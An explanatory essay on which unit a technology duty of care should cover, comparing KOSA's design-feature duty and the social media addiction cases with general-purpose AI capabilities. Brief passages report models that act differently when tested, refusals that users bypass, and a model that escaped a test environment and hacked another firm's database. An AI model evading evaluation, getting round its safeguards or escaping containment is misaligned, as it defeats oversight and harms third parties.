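# Design features or model capabilities: what a technology duty of care applies to

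## What a duty of care is and what it can apply to

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case, it belongs mainly to tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Drivers, surgeons, landlords and companies that build artificial intelligence all owe such a duty. Legislators have also started to write duties of care for particular technologies. When they do, they have to specify the unit of duty, which is the thing the company must be careful about, such as a feature of an app, a whole product or an AI model.

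### Negligence

The ordinary duty of care applies to conduct in general. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a duty that a person or company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and it covers emotional injury only in limited circumstances.

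Negligence is the tort of injuring someone by failing in this duty. *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2001) reports that nearly every American state divides negligence into four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The first two are easy to confuse. *Module 3* of the torts casebook from CALI, a legal-education publisher, explains that duty concerns whether the defendant owed this plaintiff anything, while breach concerns what the defendant should reasonably have done in the circumstances.

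One hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues illustrates all four elements. A company releases a powerful AI system without checking how criminals might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. The company owed a duty to the people it put at risk, and releasing the system unchecked may have breached that duty. There is causation because the criminal could not have made the worm without the system, and the damage is the harm.

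The company's most likely defence is that it could not have foreseen the injury, since courts usually refuse to impose liability for unforeseeable injuries. Public warnings about AI misuse, some from the developers themselves, weaken that defence. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they have over gun makers' liability for shootings. A developer might also concede the general danger but argue that the exact way the injury happened was new. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility.

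The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944, a tug's crew threw off a line in New York Harbor and six barges drifted loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and the barge sank with its cargo. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

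Hand made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

A storm or a crowded harbor raises *P*. An attendant has to go ashore sometimes, which counts towards *B*; as Hand wrote, "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand put no figures on any of this. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

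In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) illustrates the formula with a hypothetical AI developer facing a 2% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can buy one of three safety programs.

| Program | Total cost | Chance of catastrophe that remains | Expected harm the step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | a further $1 billion |
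| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | a further $800 million |

The last column applies Hand's formula by multiplying the reduction in the chance of harm by the size of the harm. Cutting the chance from 2% to 1%, for instance, reduces expected harm by 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. Each step removes far more expected harm than it costs, so a developer who stopped at the basic program would fail the test.

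The example also shows a weakness of liability as a deterrent. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the catastrophe however careful it had been, but it could lose no more than its assets, which Ramakrishnan sets at only $5 billion. Moving from the basic to the advanced program would therefore save it an expected $25 million but cost it $40 million. A negligence rule gives the same firm a reason to spend the money, because adequate care may free it from all liability.

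Nobody has reliable probabilities like these for a real AI model, and courts often rely on more tangible evidence, such as what other firms in the industry do. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a firm can follow industry custom and still breach its duty. In 1932 a court found a breach where a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer in breach even if its testing matched that of its competitors.

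### Defective design

Product liability starts from the thing sold. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists the three kinds of defect that American law recognises: manufacturing, design and warning defects. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's plan. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every copy has it.

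The usual test for a defective design comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2(b), as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and when "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe". The plaintiff therefore has to describe a safer and practicable version that the maker should have built. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the actual design against the added cost and lost usefulness of the safer one.

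The resemblance to Hand's formula is deliberate. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the Restatement, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they set out to put his test into plain words, with the alternative design as the precaution. They are defending their own work, but they support it with a state-by-state survey, in which they count twenty-five states whose courts clearly support section 2(b). Other courts refer to what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, but Twerski and Henderson maintain that even there a plaintiff rarely reaches a jury without evidence of a safer design.

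The weighing can be complicated because a part that looks easy to replace may serve several purposes. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 2008 Illinois case, a drunk driver had hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The Escort driver's seat gave way and threw him backwards, and he suffered severe brain injuries. His widow claimed the seat was defective. The manufacturers replied that a yielding seat might be safer in other kinds of collision, and might have protected the back-seat passenger in this one.

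This kind of claim is limited because the plaintiff must propose a safer version of the same sort of product, and some products have none. Twerski and Henderson use the example of alcoholic drinks, which would be safer without the alcohol but would no longer be what buyers wanted. Calling them defective anyway would condemn the whole category. They report that American courts have never done this and have left such decisions to legislatures. The Restatement leaves a narrow exception for very dangerous products of minimal social use, but no court had relied on it in the decade to 2009.

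Negligence law can go further, because it can treat the decision to put something on the market as the careless act. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On that view, a developer could be negligent in releasing an AI model with a large remaining risk, even if it knew of no way to make the model safer. Courts sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, in deference to social norms or to other branches of government. Whether an AI model is a "product" is also unsettled.

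### How developers make a general-purpose model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In traditional software, a programmer writes the function, and each step reflects somebody's decision. In a modern AI model, the function consists mostly of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes. Ramakrishnan describes how these weights are produced.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and choose an architecture, the high-level structure that organises the weights. The weights start at more or less random values. A learning algorithm then gives the model the opening of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction with the real next word, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction will be slightly better next time. After a huge number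 of repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else.

Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. The scores may come from a second model that has learned human preferences. The newer technique behind the large recent gains in mathematics and programming scores answers by checking them against a known solution. Developers may then add software around the model that lets it search the web or operate a computer.

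This kind of training rewards results without prescribing a method, so models can develop abilities that nobody specified. For example, models rewarded for correct answers began to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning first, because doing so raised their success rate on hard problems. Developers choose the data, the problems and the scoring, but they don't program the resulting abilities, so they have to test for them afterwards.

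In an evaluation, testers try to draw out dangerous abilities and measure how often the model misbehaves. A poor score on a dangerous task is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because a little more training or better surrounding software can raise performance considerably, and the most effective methods may be discovered only after release. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behavior in response.

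A developer can release a model in several ways. It can offer access through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights private, which lets it monitor for abuse, correct faults and cut users off. It can publish the weights, after which anyone can copy and alter them and the developer cannot recall them. It can also start with a few vetted users and widen access later. Companies use some of the most powerful models internally long before any public release, or without one.

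### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is anything people can get a model to do, even if nobody intended it to have that ability. For example, a programmer might paste in the code for a shop's login page, and the model might find a flaw that would let a stranger in. The programmer can use that finding to repair the page, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot might call a user's poor business plan brilliant. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Gabison and Xian place it among the behaviors language models inherit from their training.

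A safeguard limits the use of a capability without removing it. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a neighbor's wireless network may still be able to explain it. Users can sometimes get around a refusal with a cleverly worded request, and anyone who has the model's weights and modest technical skill can train the refusal away. Developers therefore combine several safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this strategy, defence-in-depth, as combining measures in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that a single failure does less damage.

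### What a duty can name

The computer worm from the negligence example could fall under at least six duties. A duty over *features* would cover parts the maker chose to include, perhaps the tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. Under a duty over the *product*, a court would examine the whole assistant as customers receive it, including its filters and warnings. A duty over the *model* would cover the underlying set of weights, which may also drive products that other firms sell. A duty over a *capability* would cover the ability to find and exploit software flaws. A duty over a *decision* would concern whether the company should have released the system based on the tests it had run. A duty over the *company* would cover its general safety arrangements, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

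Lawmakers regulate some technologies by their intended use and others by their capabilities, sometimes within one statute. Kierans and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act does both. The Act classes some systems, such as software that evaluates job candidates, as high-risk because of their intended use. It has a separate category for general-purpose models whose capabilities could cause widespread harm, whatever their intended use.

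Four questions bring out how one duty differs from another:

1. What does the duty name?
2. Can a company change that thing separately, leaving the rest of the product as it is? This is separability. A video service without autoplay still shows videos, whereas whisky without alcohol is no longer whisky.
3. How can a court or regulator test compliance? An inspector can see whether an app has an off switch. Showing that a model lacks an ability means trying to draw the ability out and failing, which may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.
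4. At what moment does the duty apply? Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a worm that escapes while a company is still testing the model that wrote it. In July 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, an OpenAI model did break out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. Product liability depends on a sale or distribution, so it does not cover harm from a model that has stayed in the laboratory. Negligence can.

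The Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill to protect minors online, applies its duty of care to design features such as autoplay and notifications, which a company can change while the rest of the service keeps running. The most serious risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, come from broad abilities that emerge in training and that no one built as separate components. This difference raises the question of whether a duty written for features such as autoplay can govern those abilities.

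## The Kids Online Safety Act: a duty over design features

Members of the US Congress have proposed versions of the *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA) since 2022, but none had become law by early December 2026. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the current Senate version, S. 1748, on May 14, 2025. The Senate leaders of both parties joined them as sponsors. Section 102 sets out the duty of care in one long sentence, a list of harms and some limits on how the government may apply it.

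### The wording of the duty

The duty applies to "covered platforms". These include social networks and other services devoted mainly to user posts, as well as online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services, if minors (anyone under 17) use them or are reasonably likely to. Exceptions include email providers, business software, schools, libraries and non-profit organisations.

A covered platform must "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent or reduce harms listed in the bill. "Reasonable care" is a term from negligence law, so a platform would not be at fault merely because a young user came to harm. "Creation" most naturally means deciding to build a feature and choosing its form, while "implementation" means putting it into use, which would include details such as whether notifications arrive overnight.

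The bill defines a design feature more narrowly than ordinary usage does, as a part of the platform that encourages or increases how often, how long or how actively minors use it. The bill's examples are infinite scrolling and autoplay, rewards and badges for heavy use, notifications, personalised features, in-game purchases, and filters that alter a person's appearance.

The list is open-ended, so a new feature would count if it made minors use the platform more. Section 102 would not cover a feature that harms minors without increasing their use. For example, a setting that reveals a child's location to strangers could be very dangerous without changing how much the child uses the app. Section 103 of the bill restricts that setting separately.

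The harms come in seven groups:

1. eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior;
2. depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them from verifiable symptoms and they relate to compulsive usage;
3. patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage;
4. physical violence, and online harassment severe enough to affect a major part of a minor's life;
5. sexual exploitation and abuse;
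6. the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling;
7. financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

Compulsive usage means persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects an activity such as sleeping, eating, learning or socialising.

The bill sets two further conditions that connect the harm to the feature. "A reasonable and prudent person" would have to agree that the platform could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and that the design feature is "a contributing factor" to it. A contributing factor need not be the main cause. For example, an appearance filter could contribute to a teenager's eating disorder that began with bullying at school. Anyone enforcing the duty must still identify a particular feature, because general evidence that an app is bad for teenagers would not meet this condition.

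The bill also has an exception for searches. A platform does not have to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", or from finding information about how to prevent the listed harms. A 15-year-old can type the name of a drug into a search box and see the results without the platform breaching its duty. The exception does not mention videos that the platform pushes to the teenager without a request. A separate clause bars the government from enforcing the duty based on viewpoints that users express in constitutionally protected speech.

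### Autoplay for a 14-year-old

Suppose a video-sharing app plays the next clip automatically, and a 14-year-old girl watches until two in the morning on most school nights. The app is a covered platform, she is a minor, and the bill names autoplay as a design feature. The definition of compulsive usage includes effects on sleep, so her habit could count as a listed harm even without a diagnosis of depression or anxiety.

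The remaining issues are foreseeability and contribution. If the company had once turned autoplay off for a random half of its teenage users, and those users had watched much less after midnight, the result would be good evidence on both. The company could run such an experiment because it can turn off autoplay without changing the rest of the app.

Reasonable care could then take several forms, and Section 102 does not prescribe one. The company might disable autoplay for teenagers altogether, disable it at night, or make it stop after half an hour. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company would have to weigh the burden of some lost advertising revenue and an extra tap between videos against the chance and seriousness of the harm.

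Section 103 is more specific than section 102. When a platform knows that a user is a minor, it must limit features such as autoplay by default and start the user on the most protective setting it offers, unless a parent decides otherwise. An inspector could check much of this by opening an account with a 14-year-old's date of birth. Checking section 102 would require evidence about harm, causes and possible alternatives. But section 102 applies whenever harm to minors is foreseeable, even if the platform doesn't know a particular user's age.

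Now suppose that the app had queued dozens of videos about extreme dieting, and that the girl developed an eating disorder. If she had searched for the first video herself, the platform would not have had to block that search. She did not request the videos that followed, so autoplay remains open to challenge. But whether autoplay contributed to her illness depends partly on what the videos contained, whereas she would have lost as much sleep watching harmless videos.

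Critics of the bill focus on cases like this. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, quotes David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that the bill "creates a duty of care for platforms to prevent harms from such content", meaning lawful speech that the government has defined as dangerous to minors. He omits the words "design feature", but his objection has some force for harms such as eating disorders, because a cautious platform might find it easier to hide every video about dieting than to show that its autoplay was reasonable. The objection is much weaker for compulsive usage. Courts have had to separate features from content in a similar way under Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of what their users post.

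### How the duty changed between 2022 and 2026

The early drafts of KOSA were not limited to design features.

| Version | Unit of duty | Central wording |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 2022 | The whole platform, including its content | Harms "posed by materials on, or engagement with, the platform" |
| Reported by committee, December 2022 | Products and services | "reasonable measures in its design and operation of products and services" |
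| Passed by the Senate, July 2024 | Design features | "reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" |
| Introduced, May 2025 | Design features that foreseeably contribute to harm | The 2024 wording, with conditions on foreseeability and contribution |
| Committee substitute, August 2026 | Design features | The 2024 wording |

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022) contains both of that year's versions of the bill. The February draft gave platforms a duty to act in the best interests of minors, and its mention of "materials" made them responsible for what other people posted. The Senate Commerce Committee's replacement kept the reference to best interests but limited the duty to reasonable measures in design and operation. The duty was still broad, because "operation" could cover how many moderators a company employs or how quickly it answers complaints,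 neither of which is a feature.

The narrower unit appears in the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), which also added the exception for searches. The Senate approved KOSA 91 to 3 in that Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A House committee approved an amended version in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), but the bill stalled in the House.

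The 2025 draft narrowed the duty again by adding the conditions on foreseeability and contribution and the clause about viewpoints. It also tied depression and anxiety to compulsive usage, whereas the 2024 text had listed them without that link. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) covers the August 2026 substitute, a full replacement text that Blackburn offered in committee. It quotes the same central phrase about design features and describes the same groups of harm. The duty has therefore applied to the same unit, the design feature, since 2024.

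Supporters defend applying the duty to design features on grounds of responsibility. Liu reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said at the August 2026 session that Congress should hold companies responsible for design choices that expose children to harmful material. Regulating design features also has a constitutional advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a law restricting speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that is hard to satisfy. Courts have found that some limits on design features do not restrict speech at all, and the government then often needs only a conceivable rational basis for the law. Each new draft moved the duty further from content, which suggests that the drafters were trying to meet the free-speech objection. The changes have not persuaded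 everyone, since Inserra's statement came after all of them.

### The House bill without a duty of care

On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, by 267 votes to 117, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The bill combines many proposals about children and the internet, including a separate part on chatbots. Its platform rules keep the name "Kids Online Safety Act" but leave out the duty of care.

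The text of the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) prepared for the U.S. House floor instead requires platforms to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four harms: serious threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm through deception. The list omits eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression and compulsive usage. A further clause clarifies that the requirement does not "impose a duty of care on a provider of a covered platform".

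The House bill does address design features in its safeguards, which require a platform to limit those that result in compulsive usage by anyone it knows, or should know, is a minor. The most protective setting must again be the default. The 14-year-old would therefore get some protection from autoplay under either bill. The bills would differ more over an appearance filter that contributed to an eating disorder without causing compulsive usage. The Senate bill would require reasonable care over that filter, but neither the House bill's list of harms nor its limit on compulsive features would cover it.

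But compliance with the House bill is easier to check. An independent auditor would examine each platform every year, count how often people used each safeguard, and describe the company's procedures for dealing with the four harms and any process it has for evaluating the effects of its design features. The bill applies mostly to the company and its internal procedures, along with a set of required controls. A company could pass such an audit with thorough paperwork and still run a feature that harms teenagers in a way the bill does not list.

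Blackburn and Blumenthal immediately objected. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, they argued that removing the duty "will only maintain the status quo". That is somewhat overstated, since the required safeguards would be new federal law. The House bill would also preserve state tort and product liability law, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so families could still sue over features in state courts.

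The two chambers have not resolved the disagreement. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended S. 1748 by voice vote on August 5, 2026. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said he would seek a full Senate vote and keep negotiating with the House. Senator Rand Paul then blocked the bill. In an October 2 opinion article, *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that the duty could push platforms to suppress lawful speech.

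Britain has already enacted a broader duty. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers of social media and search services to assess the risks their services pose to children and to take proportionate measures against them. The duties cover the whole service, including its design, operation and content. The measures can concern moderation, terms of use, user support and staff management, as well as algorithms and features. Providers must reassess the risks before making a significant change to the service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and publishes codes of practice that recommend measures. Ofcom can therefore criticise the way a recommendation system, a weak age check and slow moderation combine to harm children, without having to attribute the harm to one feature.

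### A weapons capability under the same text

Suppose a general-purpose AI assistant can guide a user through making a nerve agent, and someone follows its instructions and poisons a concert audience that includes several teenagers. Section 102 would almost certainly not have required the developer to take care over this ability, because several parts of the text exclude it.

The bill's definition of "covered platform" excludes most AI assistants, which are not forums for users' posts, games or streaming services. A lawyer might argue that an assistant is a "messaging application", which the bill does not define, but people generally use that term for apps that carry messages between people. A model that its developer sells to other companies looks more like the business software that the bill exempts. A model still in testing is not a platform, so the duty would not apply to harm that originated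 in the laboratory.

However, a social network might build the assistant into its own app, which would make the assistant a component of a covered platform. The assistant as a whole may well increase the time that minors spend on the app, but its knowledge of nerve agents almost certainly does not, so that knowledge does not meet the definition of a design feature.

The list of harms is also an obstacle because it covers only harm to minors, which leaves out every adult at the concert. The poisoned teenagers might come under "physical violence", although Congress plainly did not write that item with chemical weapons in mind. If the poisoner was 16, the exception for searches and requests would apply because he specifically requested the instructions, so the duty would not require the network to refuse him.

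Congress could remove all of these exclusions by replacing "covered platform" with "developer of an AI model" and "minors" with "any person", adding mass-casualty weapons to the list of harms, and deleting the test of increased use and the exception for requests. Some chatbot bills already adapt KOSA's wording in this way. With these changes, a developer would owe reasonable care in creating and implementing any feature that foreseeably contributes to a mass-casualty attack.

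The remaining difficulty is the word "feature". No component of the developer's product is specifically responsible for providing help with nerve agents. The ability comes from chemistry that the model learned in pretraining and from general skill at reasoning and explanation, and the same weights help a pharmacy student revise for an exam. Nobody decided to create the ability, so it is unclear what care "in the creation" of it would mean. Engineers also cannot repeat the autoplay experiment, because they have no way to disable the ability for half the users and leave everything else unchanged. The term "contributing factor" is then of little use, because the only factor anyone could name is the model itself.

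A redrafted duty would still cover parts that developers add around a model, such as a tool that lets it order chemicals online. It would fit missing safeguards less well, because a duty of care over existing features does not obviously require a company to add new ones. Autoplay is a harmful feature that a company included, whereas the likely complaint about the assistant is that the company left out a useful one, such as a filter for questions about chemical weapons. A court could treat the whole assistant as the feature and its release without a filter as careless implementation, but the duty would then apply to a product rather than to its features.

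KOSA's duty can cover a system whose behaviour comes from training. The Act's examples of design features include personalised recommendation systems, which commonly learn from data what to show each user. Such a system can send dieting videos to an anxious girl even if no engineer wrote a rule to do so. The duty can cover it because the platform can show posts in date order instead, an option that section 103 requires platforms to offer minors. A model's capabilities fall outside the duty because an assistant cannot work without its model.

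The committee's December 2022 wording would have suited AI better, because an assistant is a product, and a developer's tests, filters and access restrictions are all plausibly part of its "design and operation". Later drafts used narrower wording, probably to protect the bill from free speech challenges, so other laws that use KOSA as a model would now start from that narrower wording.

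## The social media addiction cases: separating features from content

Families, school districts and state governments have sued social media companies without waiting for Congress. They rely mostly on existing state law, including negligence and product liability, and aim their claims at features such as appearance filters and endless feeds. They focus on features largely because Section 230 and the First Amendment make it very hard to sue a platform over what its users post.

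### Why plaintiffs sue over features

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because earlier court decisions had discouraged websites from moderating posts. A website that removed some offensive posts could be liable for the ones it missed, so removing nothing was safer. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Congress wanted to protect services that moderated in good faith (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). Under the statute, nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker of any information" that someone else provided.

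Courts interpret "publishing" broadly. The Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* (2023), the first major federal ruling on the addiction claims, discusses *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) as one of two earlier cases that mark the limits of the term. In *Dyroff*, a website recommended a message board to a man based on his past interests and notified him when other people posted there. He bought heroin from another user and died. The Ninth Circuit rejected his mother's claim because the recommendations and notifications were neutral tools that helped users communicate.

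In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a video. Users allegedly believed that Snap would reward speeds above 100 miles an hour. Several young people died when their car left the road at more than that speed, and one of them had the filter open. Section 230 did not protect Snap because it could have removed the filter without touching anything its users had posted. Later plaintiffs could follow this model by blaming something the company had built and showing that a safer design would leave users' posts alone.

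The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech because of its message, and defendants can also raise it against private lawsuits. Unlike Section 230, which covers only content that other people provide, the First Amendment also covers a company's own words.

### The federal ruling of November 2023

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in Oakland, wrote the 2023 ruling in hundreds of suits on behalf of children and adolescents against the companies that run Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The companies had asked her to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and decides whether the law could give them a remedy.

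The companies argued that Section 230 barred all the product claims, and the plaintiffs argued that it barred none. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions as "all or nothing" and asked, for each alleged defect, whether the company could fix it without altering how it published third-party content. She then checked the defects that passed this test against the First Amendment.

| Alleged defect | Result | Main reason |
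|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Survived | A platform could alert parents without changing what it publishes |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Survived | The platform could still publish everything |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Survived | Deletion does not concern content |
| Poor tools for reporting child sexual abuse material | Survived | A platform could pass reports to the authorities |
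| Appearance filters, and no labels on filtered images | Survived | A filter can harm a child who never posts the image |
| No default time limits, or blocks at night and in school hours | Barred | The platform would have to publish less |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | Barred | The platform would have to publish less |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | Barred | Choosing what to show, when and to whom is publishing |
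| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Barred | A user's profile is third-party content |
| Short or disappearing posts | Barred | Length and duration are editorial decisions |
| Notifications about other users' activity | Barred | They alert users to third-party content |
| Notifications about the platform's own awards | Barred by the First Amendment | Their timing is part of the company's own speech |

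The line between features and content sometimes separates two versions of the same feature. A plaintiff could complain that an app had no tool for setting a personal time limit, but not that the app lacked a default limit. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a default limit would restrict what the platform could publish, while an optional one would leave the choice to the user. But later in the ruling she inconsistently listed default limits among the surviving claims, and compared them to physical timers and alarms.

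The plaintiffs argued hardest over recommendation algorithms. They complained that TikTok's algorithm, for example, relied more on how long a user watched each video than on what the video was about. They called this "automated attention farming" and said they did not want to change any content. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the companies' motives made no difference, because the companies pursued them through conduct identical to publishing. Otherwise, any website that made money by holding its users' interest would lose its protection. The plaintiffs also had no fix for the algorithms that would leave the publishing of other people's posts unchanged.

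Her test therefore requires that a feature can be removed without affecting the flow of other people's content. Autoplay is easy to switch off, and the Kids Online Safety Act names it as a design feature, but a plaintiff in her court could not sue over it because switching it off would affect the flow of other people's videos.

Product liability law gave Judge Gonzalez Rogers another reason to examine features separately. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts who fell seriously ill after relying on a reference book sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit held that the physical book could be a product but the ideas in it could not. Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide whether a whole social media platform is a product. Instead, she asked whether each function resembled a physical object, and found parental controls comparable to the child locks on medicine bottles.

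She also allowed the plaintiffs to claim that the companies had failed to warn users. A company can tell families that an endless feed may be addictive and still publish the same feed, so a duty to warn can apply to a feature even if the plaintiffs cannot ask the company to redesign it. But the Ninth Circuit notes that, in a later ruling in the same litigation, she expressed "skepticism" about such claims and let them continue only "for now".

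### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In a parallel group of cases in California's state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl drew the line in a different place. She decided in October 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence. One plaintiff, K.G.M., was a young woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health.

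Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked Kuhl to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. She refused in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Christina Arlington Smith v. TikTok Inc* (2025), a ruling named after a related case. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl answered that a company could be liable for harm from the feature itself, even if the feature had also led the user to harmful posts. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness was prepared to explain how such features could cause those injuries. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the features had harmed K.G.M.

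Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered the remedy for an endless feed, and a feed with an end would show fewer posts. Judge Kuhl instead considered the cause of the harm, and the way a feed keeps users scrolling might injure them whatever the posts contained. She rejected Meta's First Amendment defence on similar grounds, reasoning that an endless feed was unlike a publisher's choice of what to put in a collection because it affected users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed".

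Kuhl also declined to rule on the case feature by feature. Meta had asked for separate decisions on twenty injuries, features and warnings, but California procedure allows them only if they would dispose of a whole claim. The jury would therefore consider K.G.M.'s negligence claim as a whole. Her claim that the companies had failed to warn her also went to the jury. Her mother had learned of the dangers from a television program long after K.G.M. began using the apps, and testified that had she known earlier, she would "have never given K.G.M. a phone".

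The judge in the trial against Meta and YouTube told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen. They deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and returned their verdict on March 25, 2026. The jury found that both companies were negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America (2026).

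The phrase "design or operation" is broad, closer to the December 2022 draft of the Kids Online Safety Act than to the later wording about design features. It does not identify the features at fault, so a company that wanted to comply with the verdict would have to guess which ones the jurors had in mind.

The jury held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the harm and YouTube for 30 percent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. The 70 to 30 split therefore applied to the full $6 million.

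Meta and Google asked a California judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused on June 9, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to a July report by AP (2026).

### The objection that features and content are inseparable

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, and Eric Goldman, a law professor, object that a feed harms nobody without its content. No teenager would stay up scrolling through an endless feed that had no videos in it. On this view, a claim about a feature is really a claim about what users posted, and Section 230 should bar it.

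Neither critic's argument depends on approving of the companies. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) opens by calling Meta "a terrible company". Goldman (2024) wrote in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* that he "vigorously" disagreed with both the federal and the state rulings of autumn 2023. Meta used the same reasoning after the trial, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

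The courts replied that an injury can have more than one cause. Kuhl cited earlier decisions that refused to grant immunity merely because the harm would not have happened without third-party content. Gonzalez Rogers made the same point, although she barred the claims about feeds for a different reason. In *Lemmon*, the court allowed the parents to sue over the speed filter even though it could not have hurt anyone unless someone was driving.

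The objection is right that features and content work together, since autoplay would do nothing in an empty app. But a company could still measure how much autoplay contributes to lost sleep by turning it off for a random half of its teenage users.

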